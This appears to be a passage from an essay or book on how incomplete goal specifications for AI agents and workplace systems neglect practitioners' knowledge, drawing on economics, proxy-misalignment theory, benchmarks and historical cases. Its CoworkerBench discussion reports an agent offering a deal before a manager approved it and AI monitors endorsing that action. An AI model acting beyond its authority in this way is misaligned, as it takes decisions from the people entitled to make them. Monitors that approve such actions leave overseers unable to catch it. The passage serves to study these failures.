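The tools in both studies learned to make one narrow prediction from labelled examples, and in that respect the studies are dated. A company that builds an agent on a language model does not need a target variable. The manager can write "settle the account so that the customer need not call again" in the system prompt, and a good model will make a fair attempt at it. CarCorp's team abandoned its first definition of a good lead because it lacked the data. A team today could keep that definition in words and have an agent read each application in full, though the dealers' reasons would still be missing. Knowledge gaps are also faster to fix now, because adding a sentence to a prompt takes minutes, while relabelling thousands of images can take months.

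Someone still has to know which sentence to add. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises developers to write an agent's routines from existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents. This is sensible because these documents are available and already approved. But an agent built this way for Xerox would have received the clean manual without the technician's cheat sheet, and the billing agent gets a call script that doesn't mention repeated estimates. A reviewer who checks the prompt against the official procedure will find that they match. Developers' rules for ranking conflicting instructions can't help either, because the prompt contains no conflicting instruction.

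Permissions are a separate decision. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes an agent as a model with tools and guardrails, which are limits people set to keep its decisions in line with their intent and policy. Technical and security staff often choose the tools, and they rightly worry about what an agent could damage. The clerks would have asked for access to the meter-reading calendar. If the agent lacks it, the call log will still show an accurate answer and a closed call, but not that a booking was needed.

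### Compasses and railway tracks

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how people write such instructions. They asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution to imagine they were managers briefing a new team member on a project of several months. Each participant chose a project and spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for a competent AI system. The order varied, and an interview followed.

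The briefs for AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for people. Both kinds covered the project's purpose, goals and milestones. In the briefs for people, participants mostly gave a direction and let the colleague decide how to proceed, often including questions that invited disagreement. Petridis and colleagues compare this to handing someone a compass. In the briefs for AI, all 16 participants prescribed the output in detail, half named the sources that the system should consult, and many set points at which it had to stop and report. One man planning a house renovation listed the city departments, building records and social media posts that the AI should search. He would have left the list out for a person, because he would have hired someone who knew where to look.

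The participants expected AI to follow a brief literally and to "steamroll" ahead when it should ask questions. One worried that an AI told to use a database would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple. They wanted a system that would question the brief before starting.

All this is evidence of what experienced users believed about AI. Nobody ran the briefs on an AI system to test whether the step-by-step instructions were necessary. The participants had Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 in mind, and newer models have since overtaken these. Petridis and colleagues expect the need for such instructions to shrink as systems get better at inferring intent.

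The difference matters for practitioners because they use their discretion in the open part of a brief. A clerk told to keep customers out of debt can decide during the call whether to offer instalments. If the manager writes tracks for an agent, she makes that decision beforehand for all callers. Most of the study's participants were briefing projects in or near their own field, so they could describe a good route. The billing manager cannot, so most of the detail in her long brief will be about the official procedure. At the reporting points, an agent with a question about a strange bill will also ask the manager who wrote the brief, rather than the clerks who know the answer.

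If the agent had a general goal instead of detailed instructions, the model would decide who gets instalments based on its general idea of how billing offices behave, and the clerks would not regain that discretion. Detailed instructions can serve practitioners well if they write them. If clerks draft the rule on estimated bills, the agent can apply their judgement to every call, including the thousands they will never take. But they lose the freedom to treat the next odd case differently, unless the rule tells the agent to pass such cases to them.

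### Tests with the same omissions

Before launch, the team runs the agent on sample cases and scores the results, by hand or with another language model that applies a rubric. Developers call these tests evals. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends them to business leaders as a way to make "fuzzy goals and abstract ideas specific and explicit." Rubrics now fill much of the role that labels had for the radiology tools. They are easier to inspect, because a clerk could read a page of criteria and say what was missing, which nobody could do with a hundred thousand labelled images.

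That helps only if someone shows her the page. A manager who writes the rubric alone will probably ask whether the agent was polite, gave the correct balance and closed the call. The clerks would have added a test case about a customer with three estimated bills, and a check a month later on whether she had called again. The result of that check would arrive after the launch date. The radiology managers had the same trouble with breast cancer, where it can take a year or more to discover that a tool missed a tumour. So the team tests what it can score now. If the agent passes 98% of the cases, the figure looks like a measure of how well it handles billing calls, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. Training the agent to raise that figure can make it worse at the part of the job the tests leave out.

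### Traits, developers and incidents

Workers may also want a system to behave differently while pursuing the same goal. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers which traits an AI system should have when it helps with tasks they knew well, and asked 197 developers which traits they would design into it. The two groups rated twelve pairs of opposites, such as flexible and determined, on a five-point scale for 171 tasks. The researchers then extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks in 19 sectors by having the language model GPT-4o play both workers and developers.

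The largest gap was between the straightforward systems workers wanted and the polite ones developers aimed for, averaging 1.6 points in the 16 sectors where the difference was significant. Workers also leaned towards systems that were tolerant rather than strict, practical rather than imaginative, and flexible rather than determined, while developers leaned the other way. These differences were significant in only five, two and nine sectors respectively. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the individual and remain open to challenge. The gap over strictness was widest in education and social services, where a teacher may have good reason to accept late coursework and a client's answer may not fit any box on the intake form. A developer who requires staff to choose a box limits their discretion, perhaps intending only to keep the data tidy.

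The figures for whole sectors depend on a language model imitating the two groups. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, the gap over politeness was almost the same, though some secondary differences changed. The developers were engineers and other technical staff recruited online, and many had probably never built anything for a social worker. The survey also left out the commissioners, who may have told developers what to build.

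In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks and survey groups to study whether such mismatches lead to harm. They took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on news reports. GPT-5 classified 286 of them as workplace incidents, and 214 of these involved at least one of the 171 tasks. For each task in each incident, the model judged from the reports whether the AI had shown the opposite of a trait that workers preferred, and whether the incident would have happened without the mismatched trait. By this method, mismatched traits contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. Most often, the system was "basic" where workers wanted it to be "precise". In legal work, the system was typically "imaginative" where lawyers needed a practical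 one, and it invented references.

The 84% does not mean that consulting workers would have prevented most of these incidents. Calling a system that makes up court cases too imaginative largely restates its error, and its makers presumably did not want invented cases either. Two researchers mostly agreed with the model's judgements on a sample of 100 incidents, but they were reviewing answers it had already given.

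De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74% of the mismatches to developers, though their own counts (293 of 378) give 78%. By this they mean that the developers in the survey preferred the trait that went wrong. Nobody established that these developers had built any of the systems involved, or that the people who did build them had the same preferences. Workers and developers in the survey disagreed most sharply about manners, but these rarely feature in the incidents, and excessive politeness accounts for only 0.4% of the mismatches. Excessive politeness may merely irritate people, or, as the researchers suggest, it may do slow harm that rarely makes the news.

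De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues use Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers as one of their main examples. The system dismissed drivers largely on punctuality, with little human review, and penalised them for traffic and bad weather. They classify it as a fast system where human resources staff wanted an explainable one. But they also quote an engineer who said that Amazon regarded Flex as a great success whose benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage". If the engineer was right, the company knew about the harm and accepted it, and the developers had built what it ordered. In that case, the dispute was over priorities, or over Amazon gaining from a system that harmed drivers, and asking the human resources staff which traits they preferred would not have settled it.

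## What happens to goals that the specification leaves out

Amazon's scoring of its Flex drivers took little account of why they were late. Every specification omits something that somebody cares about. Most omissions do little harm as long as nobody pursues the specified goals very hard, but an AI system can. Economists worked out what happens when employees do so, and AI researchers later did the same for machines.

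### An objective with something missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a world with one person and one machine. The person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Her *utility* is the overall value she places on a state of the world. Every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources, so at some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can act only through the machine, and she gives it a proxy objective that includes J of her attributes, where J is smaller than L. The machine then changes the world step by step until its score on the proxy is as high as the resources allow. The attributes left out of the proxy do not affect the score.

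If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

This may not matter much if the floor is tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns cases where it is not. It requires that, for any level of utility, however low, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good be compact. Here, this means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, continued optimisation will eventually bring the person's utility down to the chosen level or below. This holds for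 every incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it names, whatever method the machine uses. The condition is also necessary, because without it there is at least one incomplete proxy that a machine could push to the limit while the person's utility kept returning to a tolerable level.

The reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it takes up, or (∂U/∂s) ÷ (∂C/∂s), where s is the amount of the attribute, U is utility and C measures the use of resources. Sensitivity usually falls as an attribute grows. Early trades may therefore benefit the person, but later ones take away things she badly needs in exchange for more of what she already has in plenty. The machine keeps trading because the proxy gives the lost attribute no weight.

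One paper gives the example of an invented social media company that values advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the well-being of its community. When its recommendation system optimised only revenue and engagement, total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell quickly, so a short trial of such a system could easily look like a success. Whichever two of the four values the system optimised, the company ended up worse off than at the start.

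### Twelve units of effort

The billing desk is small enough to calculate. Suppose it has twelve units of effort a day to divide between speed (s), preventing repeat calls (r) and spotting hardship (h), and that the value of its work is the sum of the three square roots:

V = √s + √r + √h, where s + r + h = 12

The square roots give each goal diminishing returns, so the first unit put into a goal adds more value than the tenth. An even split of four units per goal gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the highest possible value. An agent whose objective names only speed will put all twelve units into speed, and the value falls to √12, or about 3.46.

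The manager may still have been right to ask for more speed, for example if the clerks had been neglecting the queue and spending only one unit on it.

| Speed | Repeat calls | Hardship | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |

Moving effort to speed helps the desk until speed gets four units. At eight units, the desk is slightly worse off than at the start, and most of the loss comes as still more effort moves to speed. Adding repeat calls to the objective would prevent only part of the loss, because the agent would then spend six units on each of the two goals in its objective and none on hardship, for a value of 4.90.

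This toy case illustrates the trade-off but not the theorem's unbounded loss. Effort cannot fall below zero, so a desk that uses all twelve units cannot do worse than 3.46. The loss can be unbounded only if a neglected goal can keep getting worse. A household's debt is closer to this, because it can keep growing until someone deals with it.

An AI agent also adds capacity, but this doesn't fully make up for the imbalance. If the agent tripled the desk's effort to 36 units and put all of it into speed, the value would be √36 = 6, which the clerks could achieve with 12 units. Divided evenly, 36 units would be worth 10.39.

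The theorem models only one person's preferences, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left the problem of combining several people's preferences for later work. So it matters whose values the square roots describe. If they describe the manager's values, she has a knowledge gap, and seeing the fall from 6 to 3.46 should persuade her to change the objective. She will not be persuaded if they describe the clerks' values and she cares only about speed.

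### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can help. One is to make the machine keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. If an agent brought three extra units to the neglectful desk in the table and could use them only on speed, the value would rise from 5.69 to 6.69. But in practice the machine would have to leave unchanged a long list of things that nobody has written down, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard. For example, a manager who has never thought about repeat calls cannot tell an agent to keep the number of them constant.

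The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the machine could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain before she reacted. The remedy therefore also assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a named one. The person should then name the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, let the machine improve them a little, and choose again. At the neglectful desk, speed has a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other goals about 0.21, so the manager should ask for speed. When each goal has four units, all three sensitivities are 0.25 and she should stop. The machine must also work slowly enough for her to keep up. If she can revise the proxy and hold everything else constant, repeated rounds lead to the best possible state.

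All this assumes that the person revising the objective can see, at each round, how every attribute she values is doing. The billing manager sees a chart of call lengths. If she revises the objective every Monday based on that chart, she will probably ask for more speed again. The clerks could tell her when to stop asking for more speed, because they take the calls from people whose accounts the agent left unsettled.

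She might instead keep the objective and add a rule, for example that no more than 10% of callers may ring back within a week. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, warn that anything maximising a reward under explicit rules tends to end up at the limit of what the rules allow. This follows mathematically for simple linear problems but, as they acknowledge, not for all others. If the clerks had kept repeat calls at 4%, an agent under this rule could let them rise to 10%, as long as that made calls shorter.

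### Why many employers pay a fixed wage

Economists had found the same problem among human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output and know that staff would respond to bonuses. One example was a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

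In one version of their model, a builder renovating a house divides his attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and courtesy and care over details, which she cannot. How tired he gets depends only on his total effort, and he is content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, he therefore has no reason to prefer one division to another and is willing to follow the owner's wishes. But if she offers even a small bonus for punctuality, he moves all his attention to the schedule, because only that earns him more money. If the renovation is worthless without some care, the owner does best to offer no bonus.

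The shift is so complete because attention in the model is perfectly interchangeable between activities. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as competing activities get harder to measure, but it can get stronger if the activities support each other. For example, paying for test scores would be a better idea if drilling basic skills made it easier to teach reasoning.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some evidence that fits the theory. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of restaurants owned by the same chains typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees have a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let it run down.

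They also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest. A utility that gives routine calls to an agent and difficult ones to clerks is trying something similar. But the call from the woman with the doubled bill seemed routine until signs of hardship came up, so whoever takes the routine calls still has to notice when one is difficult.

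Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the result to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for letting other drivers merge, so it may be better to reward speed less, or not at all. However, a fixed wage works because people do part of their job well without a bonus, and a system that learns only from a reward has no such tendency. Language models do have something similar, because they have already been trained to be helpful before they are put to work on billing calls. The nearest thing to a fixed wage would be to tell the agent to handle those calls well, and to record their length without making it a target.

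### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions with contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would align an agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's goal by stating what the agent receives for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, for example, omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they fail to foresee situations, find it too costly to write them all down, or care about things that no court could verify. They may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. AI designers omit things for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

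Incomplete contracts still work because the written terms are only part of the agreement. In an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it either, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Courts and shared norms supply the missing term, and both parties rely on this when they sign. Whether the vase matters still depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, delivering them is more important than protecting the vase.

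A clerk at the billing desk has a target for keeping calls short, but she books the meter reading anyway because her colleagues would think it shabby not to. A work-to-rule is so disruptive because employers rely on unwritten norms like this one. These norms can also hide a bad target. If the clerks quietly soften it, the manager gets reasonable figures and few complaints, and never has to say how much hardship she would accept for a shorter queue. The clerks do this unevenly, since they also cut people short on busy afternoons, but they keep the target from having its full effect.

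### Whether agents remove the buffer

Language models pick up many shared norms from text, so an AI agent that replaces the clerks may still act as a buffer instead of applying the target exactly as written. Fear of such literal behavior was reasonable with the box-carrying robot. LaCroix and Bengio argued in 2020 that learned systems can capture intuitive knowledge that no manageable list of rules could express.

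There is good evidence that models know many everyday norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various behaviours are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They then asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behaviour and place. Its predictions were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were, and later models beat between 96% and 99% of participants. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were estimating an average while people were giving their own opinions. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When an agent misjudges a situation, every copy of it will probably do the same, whereas a clerk who misjudges one may have a colleague who judges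 it better.

A model can also know a norm but fail to act on it during a task. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space presumably does not cover active projects or files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Models often failed because they acted without checking the relevant settings or records. The models dated from early 2026 or before and could not ask questions, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

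A newer test, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), resembles office work more closely. It puts agents in simulated organisations for a working day, with other language models playing their colleagues. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but 69.7% of those that depended on relations with other people. Within that second group, they passed 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. In one task, the best agent rearranged a television schedule well, but on two of three attempts it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. When models reasoned for longer, failures to do something required fell by 30%, but failures to hold back fell by only 10%.

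These scores do not show that people would have done better. Professionals who did the same job scored much worse than the average agent on technical checks and most organisational ones, and about as well on discretion. But they were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. At a real billing desk, the buffer is people who have worked there for years, and the study included nobody like them.

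A second AI system monitoring the agent may not replace them either. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether agents had handled their workdays well, without showing the models the checks. Four of the five each objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. All of them accepted the unapproved offer to the advertiser every time, and some of their explanations described the offer and called it right.

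So the claim that agents remove the buffer is too strong. A current agent may well notice that the woman with the doubled bill asked twice when the money was due, and offer to spread the payment if it has permission. But it lacks the part of the buffer that came from belonging to this office.

### What general norms cannot supply

The clerks' knowledge includes local facts. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the software company Eon, tested whether agents could find such facts in the records of an invented business. In one question, a customer's contract showed a service credit of 0%, but a salesperson had promised a credit on a recorded call, and the correct figure was 15%. The best of 12 agents was correct in 18 of 24 attempts. On two questions where several similar records seemed to hold the answer, the agents together succeeded once in 84 attempts. The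 evidence in the benchmark was always in the data, but if a clerk promises a customer extra time and mentions it only to the person at the next desk, an agent searching the records can't find the promise.

Other goals depend on what a group has agreed, such as whether a customer who has missed two instalments gets a third chance. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn a group's rules by taking part. An AI newcomer joined a discussion in which the others shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. The newcomer did not reliably learn the rules just by remembering earlier discussions. Adding a component designed to look for rules helped, but the newcomer then also copied personal quirks that nobody enforced. It kept copying them even when this used up its limited space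 for an answer, whereas children copy pointless actions less when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

The test was deliberately hard. The rules were arbitrary, the newcomer was a small model, and the only sign of a mistake was the reply "No response." Office customs usually have reasons that colleagues can explain. But an agent that learns from the clerks' old calls could still make the same kind of error, copying one clerk's habit of rushing before lunch along with the agreed practice on instalments.

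General norms also don't settle how this utility should weigh a short queue against patience with people in debt, since they support both. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) treats the training of language models as an incomplete contract and argues that such gaps are a reason to involve the people affected in filling them.

The clerks' own interests are even harder to infer. Clerks may want enough routine calls to rest between difficult ones, or enough variety to keep their skills. An agent that is polite to every caller can still pass all the angry ones to the clerks, and learning to be polite doesn't teach it how many angry callers a clerk can handle in a day.

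## Workplace systems built to the commissioner's definition

Employers have been installing systems built to a manager's definition of a job for more than forty years, and outsiders have examined a few of them closely. Unlike the invented billing desk and the theorems about simplified people and machines, these systems were used in real workplaces. Some would hardly count as AI today, but the people who ordered them and the people who worked with them had the same kind of dispute.

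### Correct orders and closed sales

In the late 1970s Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers assemble a machine from about 400 parts. Orders often left out parts that other parts needed, and checking them took a long time. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how he built R1, later known as XCON, a program that completed an order and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together.

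McDermott's first version of R1 had about 250 rules, based on what he learned from one engineer and two manuals, and it could configure simple systems. He then showed its work to Digital's configuration experts. When they explained a mistake to him, they usually mentioned related cases that had not come up before. By September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules, and it had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. Digital then ran it on the 50 most recent orders. Six experts found 12 mistakes, only two of them at the level of detail people normally worked to. Digital's manufacturing staff began using the program in January 1980.

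Managers and plant staff both wanted orders that the plant could build, so the problem was mostly missing knowledge, and patient elicitation supplied most of it.

In *If We Build It, They Will Come*, Markus and Keil (1994) describe CONFIG, an expert system that a computer company they call CompuSys gave its sales representatives. Managers wanted a correct configuration before anyone quoted a price, because the company paid for mistakes found later. CONFIG's configurations were accurate, but most representatives made little use of it, even though CompuSys spent years improving it. CompuSys paid them to sell, other people dealt with faulty orders, and CONFIG slowed a sale down, partly because price quotations came from a separate program.

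More information about the cost of errors would probably not have changed the representatives' minds. CompuSys gained from careful configuration while the representatives lost selling time, so this was mostly a conflict of interests, which the company itself had created. In effect it had given them two specifications, one in CONFIG and the other in the pay plan, and they followed the one that paid them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who neglects the rest of the job to earn a punctuality bonus, does the same. A simpler explanation is that CONFIG was awkward, and that one program for configurations and prices would have won the representatives over. The two explanations overlap, since a better program would also have taken up less of their selling time.

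Digital's XSEL program helped its sales staff choose the parts for an order. Enid Mumford, a British researcher who had long argued for involving users in design, worked with the company on XSEL and described the project with Bruce MacDonald in *XSEL's Progress* (1989). The bookseller Powell's synopsis calls XSEL one of the first successful large-scale expert systems and highlights its end users' involvement. A synopsis is weak evidence that the system succeeded, and Mumford was judging a method she had promoted.

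Nobody can use CONFIG and XSEL to compare designing without users to designing with them unless they know much more about the company, which is identified only by the pseudonym CompuSys. Consulting the representatives would not in itself have changed what CompuSys paid them for.

### London's ambulances in 1992

The London Ambulance Service often missed national standards for how quickly an ambulance should leave and arrive. Control room staff wrote each emergency call on a paper form, and allocators who knew their part of the city chose a crew. To respond faster, managers ordered a computer-aided dispatch system that would find the nearest available ambulance and, for most calls, send it without waiting for an allocator. The control staff also wanted ambulances to arrive quickly, but for them that included noticing when a vehicle's recorded position was wrong and radioing the crew to correct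 it.

The service switched the whole of London to the new system on 26 October 1992. Watts (1993) writes in *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* that, over the next 48 hours, some calls disappeared, an answering machine picked up others, and more than one ambulance arrived at the same incident. Staff returned to a partly manual method on the second day, and to paper a week later, when a programming error stopped the system.

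According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), published the following February, the computer did not fail in a technical sense on the first two days and mostly did what its designers had intended. But the design required almost perfect information about where every ambulance was and what it was doing. Crews supplied this information by pressing buttons in their vehicles. Some messages were lost in places with poor radio reception, and some crews pressed the buttons in the wrong order or took a different vehicle from the one on the computer's list. The system then sent the wrong ambulance, or sent two, and produced more warning messages than the staff could read. Allocators had always coped with bad information by talking to crews, but the new arrangements gave them little opportunity to do so.

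Tech Monitor reported 600 emergency calls on the first day on top of the usual 2,300 or so. The inquiry attributed much of the increase to people ringing again because no ambulance had come. These repeat calls lengthened the queue and delayed more ambulances, which led still more people to ring again.

This was mainly a knowledge gap, since nobody at the service wanted slow ambulances, but the knowledge seems to have been available. Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993) summarises a radio interview in which Page, who led the inquiry, criticised managers for not listening to what staff had observed. Jim Harris, the chairman of the ambulance board, resigned. In another interview catalogued by Learning on Screen, he said the board had questioned management properly and been assured that both the system and the staff were ready. Knowledge was lost between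 staff and managers, and again between managers and the board that was supposed to supervise them, even though those higher up had at least asked or been told something. Poor relations between managers and staff probably did as much damage as ignorance.

Many other things went wrong. The £1.5 million system was cheap, its testing and the staff's training were incomplete, and the service introduced it everywhere at once. The Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, first blamed "exceptional circumstances", according to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament. By February 1993 she was telling MPs, also according to Hansard, that the inquiry had found failures "on all sides". A careful engineer could have built a system to the same definition of dispatching and tested it until it coped with lost messages. In 1996 the service successfully introduced another system, in stages and with staff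 much more involved. But it had also changed its managers and taken more time, so this success doesn't show how much listening to the control room helped.

### Bar codes on wristbands

Hospitals introduced bar codes for medicines so that a computer could check for the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The nurse scans one code on the patient's wristband and another on the drug. A nurse shares the goal of getting these right but also has to get medicines to a dozen patients on time, even when one has chewed his wristband and another has just stopped breathing normally.

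Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five and analysed computer logs. They described 15 types of *workaround*, in which a practitioner departs from the prescribed use of a system to get the work done. For example, nurses fixed patients' identification codes to computer carts and carried several patients' prescanned medicines on one cart (both cited in *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the plan for a later Dutch study). Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes, including torn labels, soaked wristbands, dead batteries, unreliable wireless connections and emergencies.

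If a nurse scans a copy of the patient's code on a cart, the computer accepts it and logs that the right patient received the right drug, even though the check didn't involve the patient. Like the invoice file that Suchman's clerks left behind, the log looks as though someone followed the procedure, but it may be wrong about whether the patient received the right drug.

The counts of 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause don't measure how often nurses scanned as they should. The logs give a better idea, since they show that nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines they charted. Some of those overrides were surely correct, for example when a pharmacy had supplied a drug without a code.

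The technology was still useful despite the workarounds. In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, Poon and colleagues (2010) observed nurses at a Boston hospital and found non-timing errors in 11.5% of administrations without bar codes and 6.8% with them. The commissioner's plan worked, though perhaps less well than it could have. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations in hospitals, reports that scanning improved accuracy and consistency, but that frequent interruptions and a poor fit with clinical routines could easily undo the benefit.

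Most of the 31 causes suggest a knowledge gap. Whoever bought the scanners pictured dry wristbands and charged batteries, and a morning on the ward would have corrected that. Many of the causes, such as a flat battery, seem to be maintenance problems that involve no disagreement between nurses and managers about what the job is, but this seems less true of others. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, includes time pressure among the conditions that researchers had linked to workarounds, and replacing batteries would not reduce the number of patients each nurse has. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) describe an inevitable tension in using workarounds to be a "good nurse". A nurse who knows the rule and its purpose but breaks it to get a patient's painkillers there on time is giving punctuality more weight than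 the hospital does, which is a priority gap. She may be wrong, and *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, based on observations in four Dutch hospitals, treats workarounds as a potential danger to patients.

### What a score predicts and what a screener decides

When someone reports that a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, may be in danger, a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016 they have also had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records on everyone in the report. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse regardless of the score, so the score affects only other reports, mostly of neglect.

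Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page gave the tool the "singular goal of improving child safety". The county had good reason to want help, because before 2016 it expected screeners to review each family's records but gave them little guidance on how to use them, and the screeners never found out what happened to the children afterwards. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's Department of Human Services, argues in NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle* that nobody should have to make some 15,000 screening decisions a year with such imperfect information.

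Child safety is hard to measure, so the model instead estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The screener sees only the highest score among the children in the household. If it is 18 or more, the software normally recommends an investigation, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

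Screeners must instead decide whether a new report calls for an investigation now. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the tool uses foster placement as a stand-in for long-term maltreatment, while workers look at the child's immediate safety. Grimon and Mills give an example in *Better Together* (2025), their study of a similar tool in another county. A child with a long history of reports will probably have a high score, but the county should not investigate when the new allegation, even if true, would not be abuse or neglect under state law. In that county, a score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal, and a score of 15 meant a 14% chance. The software displayed these probabilities, but the workers appear to have discussed only the scores.

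#### How screeners used it

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors. The workers based their decisions mainly on the details of the allegation and on who was making it. Some families had high scores because they had been reported many times, but a screener who had talked to the people involved might conclude that two separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. In one case the score seemed high because of a father's record, but the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the workers asked for an investigation because of a visiting relative who wasn't in the model's data.

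Few of the workers knew what data the model used. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers guessed at scores before running the tool, almost as a game, and sometimes ran it twice, with and without one family member, to see what changed. Their one influence on its design came in 2018, when its developers added the type of allegation to the model because workers wanted it to count. That helped only a little, since a category such as "Parent/Child Conflict" doesn't show that the caller has a grudge.

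A software fault provided a better test of screeners' judgement than thirteen people's accounts of their own. For a time, the tool showed some wrong scores because it was reading certain records as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares screeners' decisions with both the displayed scores and the correct ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the one displayed, and only about 30% otherwise. They had evidently found the missing information in the records or heard it on the phone.

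They were less successful at resisting false alarms. Screeners sent on 66% of all reports that the software flagged for mandatory investigation, and still sent on 57% of those it flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues defined a mistake by comparison with the score the model would have given if it had worked properly. Their result therefore shows that experienced screeners can often work out roughly what that score would have been. It does not confirm the workers' claim to Kawakami and colleagues that they know better than a functioning model.

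#### Who improved on whom

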